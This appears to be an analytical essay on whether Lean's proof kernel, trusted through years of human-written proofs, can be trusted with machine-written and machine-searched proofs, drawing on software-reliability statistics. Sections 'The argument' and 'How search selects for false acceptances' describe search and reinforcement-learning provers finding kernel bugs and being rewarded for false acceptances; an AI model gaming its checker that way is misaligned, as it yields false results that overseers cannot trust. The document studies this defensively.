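# Human-written and machine-searched proofs as inputs to proof checkers

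## How a proof checker works and what reaches it

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking every step against the rules of a logic. Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle are among the best known. Mathematicians have used them on proofs that are hard for human referees to check, such as that of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of this conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Lean is now the most popular of these systems among mathematicians, and its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors.

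In 2026, machines took over much of the proof writing. Anthropic's AI system produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, about five times the size of Mathlib. These machine-written proofs go through a checker that people came to trust through its use on human-written proofs. Whether that trust is justified for machine-written proofs depends on what the checker does and what kind of input it has received so far.

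### One theorem, from source text to verdict

Here is a small theorem in Lean: if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line introduces two propositions and a proof `h` of "p and q", then states the goal after the last lone colon. `by` opens a list of tactics, commands that build a proof piece by piece. `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and the next two lines prove them using the second and first halves of `h`, respectively.

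The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros expand shorthand such as `∧`. The elaborator then translates the result into Lean's much simpler core language, running the tactics as it goes. What comes out is a proof term, the fully detailed object that the kernel will check:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
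  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The proof no longer contains any tactics. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an element of that type, so this proof is a function. It takes p, q and `h` and returns a proof of "q and p" built from the right and left halves of `h`.

The kernel makes the final decision on a proof, following steps described in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the kernel. It first runs routine tests to confirm that the name is unused, that the stated type is in fact a type, and that this type has no dangling variables. It then works out the type of the proof term, starting from the innermost parts. `And.right p q h` has type q, `And.left p q h` has type p, and `And.intro q p` needs exactly those two in that order, so the whole function takes a proof of "p and q" to a proof of "q and p". Last, the kernel compares this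 computed type with the one the user stated, which the book singles out as the step where correctness is at stake. The two types must be definitionally equal, meaning that they are the same after computation. For `swap` they match symbol for symbol. If the tactics had put the two halves of `swap` in the wrong order, the types would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected the term. For `2 + 2 = 4`, the kernel would have to do the addition to compare the types.

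However complicated or buggy a tactic is, it cannot get an invalid proof accepted if the kernel is correct, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces. Only the kernel has to be right, and its developers keep it small. Even so, besides inferring types and computing, it has to check inductive types and has special code for number and string literals. Inductive types are defined by listing the ways to build their elements, as the natural numbers are built from zero and successor, and they may refer to one another or nest inside other types. The elaborator rewrites much of what a user types before it reaches the kernel. For example, the core language has no pattern matching or recursive definitions, so the elaborator turns both into lower-level induction principles.

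### What can be wrong with a checked theorem

A soundness bug is an error in a checker that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable. In Lean, `False` is a type with no way to build an element, so a proof by cases on a supposed proof of `False` has no cases to handle and proves any statement. The term "false acceptance" is slightly broader and covers any case in which a checker accepts something that is not a valid proof, even if the statement is true.

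If the rules of the logic are inconsistent, even a kernel with no bugs would accept a proof of `False`. Logicians guard against this by translating type theory into set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that does this for a close relative of Lean's logic.

More mundane is a programming mistake in the kernel, where the rules are fine and the code fails to enforce them. Lean had one in July 2026, in its handling of nested inductive types. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, is explicit that the fault lay in the implementation and left the theory intact. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.)

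The kernel also relies on a compiler, a memory manager and libraries for strings and large numbers, and any of these can give it a wrong result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in Lean's low-level string-slicing function that was enough to make the editor show its check marks beside a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem, although Ilunga does not class the fault as a kernel soundness issue.

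Finally, the statement can be wrong even when the proof is valid. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it is false and has no valid proof. Wrong statements that do have valid proofs are more dangerous. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a discussion thread among Lean users, gave a two-line example: redefine the plus sign on natural numbers to mean multiplication, then prove `1 + 0 = 0`. The theorem passed the standard checks of the time, and every step is valid, since one times zero is zero. Larger mismatches occur in practice. Xena counts around 38 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not said that it did). Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026),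 in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one.

Wrong statements may well be the most common of these failures, but they are translation errors, and the checker worked correctly. Logicians look for inconsistencies in the rules by studying them directly, not by counting years of use. A record of past use is evidence about software, so the worry about machine proofs concerns the kernel's code and the runtime underneath it.

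### Two routes to the kernel

Most declarations come from ordinary source text like `swap`. For these, the elaborator builds the term and checks that its parts fit together, and then the kernel checks it again. An ill-typed term, one that applies a function to the wrong sort of argument, normally produces an error message before the kernel runs.

The other route skips that first check. Lean users can write metaprograms, which run inside the proof assistant, build terms or declarations, and can send them straight to the kernel. Every tactic is a metaprogram, but less conventional metaprograms can build declarations that no ordinary source text would produce. Exported files can also contain such declarations, because an export is a list of declarations in the kernel's language and whoever writes the file chooses what goes in it.

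Whether the July 2026 bug could do harm depended on how a declaration reached the kernel. The kernel failed to type-check certain arguments in a declaration. This was harmless for ordinary source, because the elaborator catches the bad term, and only a metaprogram could get it through. Some Lean users proposed restricting metaprograms. De Moura called this misguided because the elaborator is untrusted by design, an attacker could write the compiled library files directly, and the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself. That principle seems right, but it also means that for years the elaborator was an accidental filter for the kernel, and a kernel check that duplicated one of the elaborator's could be missing without anybody noticing.

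An ordinary prover can also take the second route. A Lean file can contain metaprograms alongside its theorems, so an AI system that writes whole files can take this route unless someone prevents it.

A bug is more serious if it survives export to a file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it requires a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The nested-type bug that the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes is worse because the flaw is in the declaration itself, so any export of the declaration includes it.

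### Second checkers and Comparator

An independent checker is a separately written kernel that rechecks exported proof terms. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Type Checking in Lean 4* suggests picturing several checkers as overlapping circles, where the user relies only on the overlap being free of bugs. A false proof gets through only if every checker accepts it, and the checkers do not share a compiler or a library for large numbers.

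Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is unimpressed by independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He gave the recent example of a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean and an out-of-date copy of nanoda through two unrelated bugs. Two days later, de Moura partly answered him by reporting that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can catch such errors, but since Selsam went looking for them, it is little evidence of how often a second kernel would matter in ordinary work.

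Comparator instead compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement. Rute asked for an official tool of this kind in 2025, and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has since built it. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works. The person who wants a theorem proved writes a challenge file with the statement and a blank proof, and the other party sends a solution file. Comparator builds both files inside a sandbox, so that hostile code cannot tamper with the machine, and exports them to the kernel's language. It checks that every declaration the statement depends on is identical in the two files, which rules out a redefined plus sign. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it replays the whole solution through the Lean kernel.

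That rules out many tricks, but the guarantee explicitly assumes that the Lean kernel is correct. Turning on nanoda, an optional second kernel in Comparator, protects against a bug in the Lean kernel's own code, because the guarantee then requires only one of the two kernels to be correct.

Extra kernels have become easier to run. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) announced a command that rechecks a project with four other kernels, some of which have their own correctness proofs. He also concedes that external checking does not yet scale to the largest developments, which makes the largest machine-written proofs the hardest to recheck. One repository he lists exceeds 50 million lines.

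### Who sends what

Reliability engineers use the term operational profile for how often each kind of input reaches a system. For a proof checker, call it the input distribution of a given source of proofs. The failure region is the set of inputs on which the checker gives a false acceptance. If a source sends input *x* with probability *P*(*x*), the chance that its next declaration causes a false acceptance is the sum of *P*(*x*) over the failure region *F*:

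*P*(*F*) = Σ *P*(*x*), for *x* in *F*.

*P* depends on who or what writes the proofs, while the failure region is fixed by the checker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten million declarations by human authors falls in the region. Mathlib, with roughly 400,000 theorems and definitions, would then have 0.04 false acceptances on average, and almost certainly none. If another source's rate were one in a thousand, the same kernel would falsely accept about 400 declarations in the same amount of work.

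"Machine proofs" covers at least three sources with very different distributions.

**Imitation.** A language model trained on human proofs writes similar ones, or translates published papers into Lean, which Hales calls autoformalisation. It uses the same library and tactics as human authors, so the distribution of its proofs is probably close to the human one, at least at first.

A machine-searched proof comes from a system that tries many candidates and keeps what the checker accepts. Some of these systems are traditional automated provers. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) used them alongside human work to settle 22,028,942 possible implications between simple algebraic laws, with every answer checked in Lean. Other systems are language models trained by reinforcement learning, where an accepted proof earns a reward that makes similar attempts more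 likely. Proofs found by search are not necessarily strange. When one simple algebraic law implies another, there is always a proof by repeated substitution, and millions of such proofs from a prover could well exercise less of the kernel than a graduate student's proofs do.

In an **attack**, or bug hunt, people or AI agents try to make the checker accept a false statement. Hulin and Selsam found their bugs this way. An agent told to do this looks for inputs that make the checker fail, so we can infer almost nothing from its success rate about how often proofs from the other sources would do the same.

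These categories overlap in practice, because reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that imitates, and one model can do all three jobs under different instructions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* avoids the problem by counting unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", whatever their origin. That is sensible caution for a user deciding which checks to run, but it doesn't estimate how often an honest prover goes wrong.

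### The argument

Users would probably have already found any kernel bug that everyday human proofs could trigger. Hundreds of people have checked hundreds of thousands of theorems with Lean, and a mathematician whose obviously false lemma was accepted would want to know why. The remaining bugs should therefore be triggered mostly by proofs unlike the ones people write. People avoid such proofs for reasons unrelated to whether the kernel handles them correctly. They copy the library's idioms and write source text that the elaborator can process, reviewers send back anything bizarre, and hardly anyone spends a week trying to prove something they believe to be false.

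A search system need not have any of these habits, and it keeps whatever the checker accepts. If it is given a false statement, such as a misprint or a false conjecture nobody has refuted, no valid proof exists, so any success is a false acceptance. If training then rewards that success, the model will repeat it. Rute described this mechanism in 2025, saying that a model trying millions of things at random finds a bug and learns to repeat what worked, without any devious plan. On this view, a checker's clean record with human authors is almost no evidence of how it will perform with machine ones, and the first false theorem could appear in a development too large for anyone to read.

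The argument needs several things to be true, and they are separable.

1. Years of failure-free use say little about inputs that were rare or absent in those years.
2. Machine proofs differ from human ones in the terms that reach the kernel. Odd-looking source text is not enough, since the elaborator may turn it into the same few kinds of term.
3. The remaining bugs really do lie off the human paths, in features or combinations that human-written libraries seldom exercise.
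4. Provers reach those bugs when their only instruction is to prove theorems. A bug hunt shows that a bug exists and that a capable agent can find it, which is a good deal less than this.
5. Whatever else stands in the way, whether a second kernel, Comparator or a reader who finds the theorem implausible, fails to stop the false proof.

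## What years of use without a known failure can show

A proof checker's kernel is deterministic, so the same version always gives the same verdict on the same declaration. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why engineers still talk about the probability that such a program fails. A program that fails on some input will fail on it again until somebody repairs the fault, but nobody knows when the next such input will arrive. The randomness comes from the inputs users supply, so a failure rate always describes a program together with the people or machines that use it.

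In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs explains how to draw up an operational profile, which records how often users perform each operation, and use it to guide testing (Musa, 1993). In an example from Musa (1999), 15% of a telephone system's operations are fax calls, and 18% are answered voice calls that involve no pager. Testers who follow the profile spend most of their effort on the most common operations. That is efficient as long as the users stay the same, but the rarest operations get the least testing.

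### The bound of three over *n*

Suppose that each input from some source has the same unknown probability *q* of causing a false acceptance, and that the inputs are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, use the same model for mishaps of autonomous vehicles. One input passes without a failure with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* inputs all do so with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* were large, a long clean run would be a surprise. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

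(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, (1 − *q*)^*n* is very nearly e^(−*nq*). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives *nq* = ln 20, which is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

If each of Mathlib's roughly 300,000 theorems counts as one input, and nobody has found a false acceptance among them, the limit is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. The exact size of the library hardly matters. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* has an earlier count of 220,675 theorems, which would give a limit of about 1 in 74,000.

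The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 100,000, a clean run this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 100,000. A kernel that failed on 1 in 10,000 of Mathlib's theorems would have had about one chance in ten trillion of getting through all of them without a failure. So the record quite firmly rules out a kernel that often fails on the sort of theorem people put into Mathlib.

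*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) takes the conditions for this bound from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems. The tests must be independent and follow the same distribution as real use, and somebody must notice every failure. The paper's example is the software that shuts down the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which engineers put through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The conditions are reasonable there. The software returns to the same initial state after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next. Every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down, so a failure is hard to miss.

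A proof checker meets these conditions much less well. Switching from human to machine proofs changes the distribution of inputs, and even for Mathlib's own theorems, it is doubtful that the checks are independent or that failures would be noticed.

### Which bugs survive long use

Users tend to find the most frequently triggered faults first. In 1984 E. N. Adams published estimates of fault frequency in nine IBM software products, and Littlewood reprints the table. Adams grouped faults by how long a product would have to run, on average, before a given fault appeared. This time ranged from 19 months for the most frequent class to 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, for the rarest. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class.

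The table also shows that those faults mattered little to IBM's customers. In the first product listed, the class of faults that cause failures least often holds 34% of the faults but accounts for less than 1% of the expected failures, while the two classes that cause failures most often hold 1.9% of the faults and account for about two thirds. A maintainer could therefore prevent nearly all the expected failures while leaving a third of the faults in place.

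These were large commercial systems, and a small kernel need not have the same spread of faults, but the mechanism is general. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show its effect on a command and control system under test. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers had found the frequent faults early, and each later repair removed a fault that caused failures less often.

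The rate of "once in 5,000 years" depends on how IBM's customers of the time used the software as well as on the fault itself, which matters for proof checkers. A customer who used some obscure function every hour might have met one of these faults within a week. Long use by one group removes the faults that the group triggers, so the remaining faults are rare for that group but may not be rare for others.

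### Moving the bound to another source

Let *q*_H be the false-acceptance rate for human proofs and *q*_M the rate for some source of machine proofs. Both are sums over the same failure region, with different weights. If the machine source produces each input in that region at most *R* times as often as people do, then

*q*_M ≤ *R* × *q*_H.

If *R* is 1,000, an invented figure, the limit of 1 in 100,000 for human proofs becomes 1 in 100 for machine proofs. The 300,000 human theorems are then equivalent to only 300 tests of how the kernel handles machine proofs.

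The difficulty is that nobody can measure *R* directly, because nobody knows where the failure region is. Bishop and Povyakalo get around this by dividing inputs into classes and assuming the worst about where the faults are. If class *i* had *n*_i clean tests and makes up a share *p*_i of the new use, their 95% limit on the failure rate in the new use is approximately

3 × the largest value of *p*_i/*n*_i.

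The class with the fewest tests relative to its new share of the work sets the limit. In their numerical example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes, and one class has 6 of the tests, or 0.2%. If real use has the same proportions, the limit is about 0.1%. If that class instead makes up 10.2% of real use, the limit rises 51-fold, to about 5% (4% by an exact calculation), even though the program is unchanged and 90% of its work is the same as before.

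The same arithmetic applies to a kernel. Suppose 30 of Mathlib's 300,000 theorems use some unusual feature, and a machine prover uses it in a tenth of its proofs. The 30 and the tenth are again invented. Thirty clean tests only show that the feature fails less than about 10% of the time, so up to 1% of the machine proofs could be false acceptances. That is the same thousandfold increase as above, even though most of the prover's output would look ordinary.

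If people have never used the feature, the record contains no test of it, and no finite *R* covers the change. The kernel could fail on every input that uses the feature and still have no known failure. Someone who knew that only 1% of machine proofs used the feature could conclude that it causes failures in at most 1% of them, but that bound would come from studying the machine proofs, not from the record.

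A prover that writes only simple proofs may instead have a lower false-acceptance rate than people do, in which case the human bound would be too cautious for it. The calculation requires both distributions, and we can't determine them just from knowing that one source is a machine.

Changes of this kind seem to affect real products. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) plots the field record of a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of usage. Bishop suggests that the drop may reflect the move from field trials to full operation, though the data cannot confirm this.

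Bishop's method rescales a bound by how often each piece of code runs. In a toy program, testers send 99% of the runs down one branch and 1% down another of the same length. If users then split evenly between the branches, the bound rises about 17-fold. If the testers had split their runs evenly, no later split would have raised it. This is a decent argument for deliberately testing the parts of a kernel that people seldom use, and Bishop and Povyakalo reach a similar conclusion. In their example, 300 extra tests of the neglected class, equal to a tenth of the original total, cut the increase from about fortyfold to a little over twofold.

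All of this depends on choosing classes within which human and machine inputs cause failures equally often, and that is a strong assumption. Bishop concedes that a fault's failure rate can change even if its code runs as often as before, because the code may receive different values. For example, a routine for multiplying whole numbers could run correctly a billion times on numbers below a million and fail only on numbers with ten thousand digits. Counting how often the kernel executes each line would not reveal that the routine had never run on numbers that large.

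### Dependent proofs and unnoticed errors

Even for human-written proofs, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is too optimistic, partly because the theorems in a library are far from independent. Mathlib's contributors follow shared conventions and build on each other's lemmas, and one popular tactic can produce thousands of terms with the same shape. If the kernel handles one of those terms correctly, it will very likely handle the others correctly too, so they add little information about its reliability.

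In a crude model of this effect, the *n* proofs fall into *m* groups, and either all the proofs in a group trigger a bug or none does. A clean run then has probability (1 − *q*)^*m*, and the limit is 3/*m* instead of 3/*n*. If Mathlib's 300,000 theorems formed 3,000 groups of 100, the limit would be 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured the real number of groups, and it would depend on the bug, because two proofs may use one part of the kernel in nearly the same way and another part in quite different ways.

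Failure-free tests are weaker evidence when they depend on one another, but they are still evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the assumption of independence and include the assessor's doubts about it in the calculation. They still get a confidence bound from failure-free tests. But the assessor has to state how strong those doubts are, and it is hard to know how to do that for a mathematical library.

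Rechecking old proofs does not test a kernel any further. Every time someone rebuilds Mathlib from source, the kernel checks the whole library again, but, hardware faults aside, the same kernel must give the same verdicts. The amount of testing a kernel has had therefore depends on how many different inputs it has checked, and the number of users and the number of years are poor measures of that.

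The other reason is that a false acceptance can go unnoticed. Suppose a contributor states a true lemma, a tactic with a bug produces an invalid term for it, and the kernel wrongly accepts the term. The contributor sees that the lemma, which everybody already believes, has been accepted and moves on, and nobody reads the proof term. Using the lemma in later work won't cause a contradiction, because the lemma is true.

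*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*, a study of how much confidence test results justify, says the usual confidence figures assume a perfect oracle, which reports a failure if and only if there is one. Mathlib has no such oracle. It relies mostly on a mathematician's sense that a theorem looks wrong, which can reveal a failure only when the theorem is in fact wrong.

If people notice only a share *d* of false acceptances, the clean record limits the rate of noticed ones, *d* × *q*, to 3/*n*, and so limits *q* itself only to 3/(*nd*). With *d* = 1%, an invented figure, a limit of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. The kernel has still failed if it accepts an invalid proof of a true statement. That may do little harm for the theorem in question, but the same bug might let through a false statement next time.

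These corrections multiply. If the limit starts at 1 in 100,000, only 1% of false acceptances are noticed, and machine proofs enter the failure region 1,000 times as often, the limit becomes 100 × 1,000 / 100,000, which is 1. On these numbers, which are made up but not absurd, the whole of Mathlib puts no limit on how often the kernel would falsely accept a machine proof, though the actual rate could still be low or even zero.

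### How search selects for false acceptances

So far the inputs have been finished proofs. With a search system, most attempts fail and are discarded. Keeping only the attempts the kernel accepts changes the odds that an accepted proof is wrong, even if the kernel almost never makes a mistake.

For a given prover and a given statement, let *s* be the probability that one attempt is a valid proof, and *f* the probability that it is an invalid one that the kernel accepts anyway. In *N* attempts one expects *sN* honest successes and *fN* false acceptances. Everything else disappears, so the false share of the accepted proofs is

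*f* / (*s* + *f*).

This is also the probability that the first accepted proof is a false acceptance, if the attempts are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is 0.000001. On an easy problem with *s* = 0.1, the false share is about 0.001%, which is negligible. On a very hard problem with *s* = 0.0000001, it is about 91%, even with the same kernel and prover. When honest success is rarer than false acceptance, most accepted proofs are false acceptances.

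The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than true cases. A false statement is the extreme case, because *s* is zero and the false share is therefore 100%, however small *f* is.

An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose a prover makes a million attempts on easy problems and ten million on very hard ones, with the same invented rates. The easy problems yield about 100,000 valid proofs and one false acceptance, and the hard ones yield about one valid proof and ten false acceptances. Someone who sampled the combined collection at random would find about 1 in 9,000 proofs to be invalid and might be satisfied with that. But ten of the eleven invalid proofs are for the hard problems, which are the ones people would most like to see solved.

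People select too, and the same formula applies to them. A mathematician who tries for years to prove a famous conjecture in Lean also has a tiny *s*, but makes far fewer attempts than a machine. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate per input. If *p* is one in a million, a person who makes a thousand attempts has a 0.1% chance of encountering a false acceptance, while a machine that makes ten million is almost certain to encounter one. The person's *f* is probably also smaller, because a person would not submit most of what a machine might try.

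The length of a search is therefore a clue to how far to trust its result. In the easy case above, the search finds a proof after about ten attempts. In the hard case, the kernel accepts something after about 900,000 attempts on average, whether or not it is valid. A proof found after a very long search deserves more checking than one found quickly, even though the kernel accepts both.

The formula's weak point is that it takes *f* as given. If a prover only produces ordinary terms, *f* might be exactly zero, and then no amount of selection matters. If a prover tries stranger things as problems get harder, *f* would be larger on the problems where *s* is smallest. If training rewards false acceptances, *f* rises from one round to the next. Only observing actual provers can settle which of these cases is realistic.

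### How long a clean record would have to be

For the hard problem above, the kernel's *f* must be below about one in a billion to keep the false share below 1%. By the three-over-*n* rule, showing this from a record with no false acceptances would take 3 billion independent attempts from the same prover, with somebody able to notice every false acceptance.

Aviation has similar numbers. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini also conclude, by a different argument, that testing for such a low failure rate is impractical, and add that better statistical methods would not help because there is too little evidence.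 They cite British guidance for nuclear plants against claiming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for any safety-critical software, and report that the industry makes up the difference with separate safety mechanisms.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which may apply to proof checkers. If a system receives inputs slowly in real use but can process them quickly in tests, testing takes less time. In their table, a system that receives one input a month, but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, needs only 16 days of testing. The kernel doesn't have to answer at a particular moment, so testers can run it as fast as their computers allow. At a tenth of a second each, 3 billion attempts would take about nine and a half years on one processor, or three and a half days on a thousand.

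Testers need inputs like those the prover really produces, and a way to recognise a false acceptance, more than they need time. One way to get both is to give the prover statements known to be false and otherwise let it work as usual. Any proof the checker accepts is then a false acceptance. The attempts may still not be fully independent, because a model tends to repeat itself, and a prover may behave differently when no valid proof exists. The resulting record would still be far more relevant than Mathlib's.

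### What else the years of use bring

Someone who trusts Lean's kernel could fairly object that the count of theorems leaves out what people know about the kernel itself. It is a small program that implements a well-studied logic, and over the years people have read its code, repaired the faults they found and learned how it works.

Bayesian statistics has a place for such knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what is already known, and updates it on the record. In Littlewood and Strigini's treatment, the simplest kind of prior behaves like an extra stretch of clean use. If prior knowledge is worth *b* clean inputs, and *n* real ones have followed without failure, the probability that the next *m* inputs also pass is

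(*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *n* + *m*).

With no prior knowledge, *b* is zero, and after *n* inputs with no failure there is an even chance that the next *n* will also have none. This is less reassuring than the 3/*n* bound may suggest. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about five times the size of Mathlib. If lines of code are a fair measure of the number of inputs, and if the human record applied to that proof, the chance of checking it with no failure would be 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. Most people who know the kernel would presumably put the figure much higher. If they are right, it is mostly because of what they know about the kernel rather than because of its record.

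Now suppose the prior knowledge is equivalent to 10 million clean inputs. The chance that the next 300,000 theorems will pass is 97.1% before anyone checks Mathlib, and the chance for another 300,000 is 97.2% after Mathlib has passed, so the record makes almost no difference. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point, showing that an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must practically believe in the million hours from the start. They accept strong priors in principle but insist that these need their own scientific basis.

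Of the grounds that the kernel's defenders have for trusting it, repairs are the easiest to assess, and Bishop explicitly gives credit for them. The probability that a fault with failure rate *λ* causes no failure in *T* tests and then causes one on the next test is *λ*(1 − *λ*)^*T*. This is small if *λ* is small, because the fault seldom causes a failure, and also if *λ* is large, because testers will already have found and removed the fault. The maximum, at *λ* = 1/(*T* + 1), is just below 1/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718. With *N* faults at the outset, the probability of failure on the next test is therefore below *N*/(e*T*). For ten faults and 300,000 tests, that bound is about 1 in 80,000.

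So a history of promptly repaired failures can be about as good evidence of reliability as a history with no known failures. But the calculation assumes that users notice every failure, that no repair adds a new fault and that the input distribution stays the same. Machine proofs therefore cause the same problem for it as for the simple bound.

There is also no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. For safety-critical software, Littlewood cautiously advises treating a fixed program as new and counting only its failure-free use since the fix. This would be harsh for a nuclear protection system but is fairly mild for a kernel, because developers can recover the old tests by running the new version over all of Mathlib. Rechecking old proofs is real testing only after a fix like this.

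Reading a checker's code can show whether a rule is right even if no human proof has ever used it, so this evidence, unlike a record of use, does not depend on the input distribution. Experience in other fields suggests that it may justify only limited confidence. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive tests, and the largest automated code analysis of its kind. The original requirement was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but according to Littlewood, the experts' consensus was that all this evidence together supported only 1 in 1,000. That system had 100,000 lines of code, so a much smaller kernel might do better.

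The most promising form of the objection concerns simplicity. Littlewood suggests that for a simple enough program it makes sense to give a probability of perfection, meaning the probability that it has no faults. This is very useful for the question of machine proofs because perfection is the only property that carries over from human proofs without correction. If the failure region is empty, the false-acceptance rate is zero for every source of proofs, however strange the proofs are.

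But a clean record does little to establish it. Suppose an assessor gives a kernel a 50% chance of being perfect, and assumes that if it is imperfect, human proofs trigger a false acceptance at some rate *q*. After 300,000 clean and independent human proofs, with every failure noticed, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of perfection of 1/(1 + (1 − *q*)^300,000):

| Rate *q* if the kernel is imperfect | Probability of perfection after the clean record |
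|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 57% |
| 1 in 10 million | 51% |

Years of use without a known failure are excellent evidence against bugs that people would trigger often, but almost no evidence against bugs that they would trigger once in ten million proofs. Adams's table suggests that we should expect the second kind to remain in a program after long use.

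Lean's kernel, for example, contained the bug in nested inductive types until July 2026, so its probability of perfection was zero, and Mathlib's clean record had given no sign of the bug. The repaired kernel may be perfect, but if it is not, checking more theorems of the usual kind is unlikely to reveal that. Evidence about the code itself could be more informative. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that mathematical proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but judged that no such programs existed yet. The kernels with correctness proofs that de Moura announced in 2026 are plausible candidates.

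## How human and machine proofs differ

Mathlib's clean record applies to machine proofs only to the extent that the kernel receives similar terms from them. Human and machine proofs should therefore be compared by their proof terms, but much of what people notice about machine proofs, such as their length and clumsy names, is in the source text.

### What Mathlib's rules do to the kernel's input

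Everything in Mathlib's main branch must compile, pass automated tests and be approved by a maintainer, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. It may not contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Contributors submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that others review, and under the guide these should be small. Anyone who used AI must explain how, and a label marks pull requests with a lot of model-written code. A "human" proof in Mathlib is therefore one that people have reviewed, even if a model drafted it.

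Many of the conventions affect only the source text. The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* limit lines to 100 characters, and its *Pull Request Review Guide* shows a reviewer renaming `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1` to `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. Line breaks never reach the kernel, and a name is only a label there. The review guide also recommends the tactic `gcongr` over citing the lemma `mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left` because it reads better. But `gcongr` finds and applies lemmas of that kind, so the proof term should hardly change.

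Reusing existing results changes the proof term that the kernel checks. When a proof cites a library lemma, the term contains a reference to the lemma, which the kernel has already checked, instead of a fresh copy of the argument. Reviewers ask whether a result already exists, perhaps in a more general form, and Lean's `exact?` tactic helps them search for it. They also ask authors to split long proofs into lemmas, which gives the kernel several small terms instead of one large one.

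Mathlib's design also limits how much the kernel has to compute when it compares types. Mathlib builds the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, but *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) notes that only a few files rely on that construction. Everything else uses general results such as completeness, so the kernel seldom has to unfold a real number into a sequence. Reviewers also look for "diamonds", where Lean can reach the same structure, such as the addition on a ring, by two routes, and check whether the two versions are definitionally equal. These practices are presumably meant for convenience, but they also favour terms that the kernel can easily test for equality.

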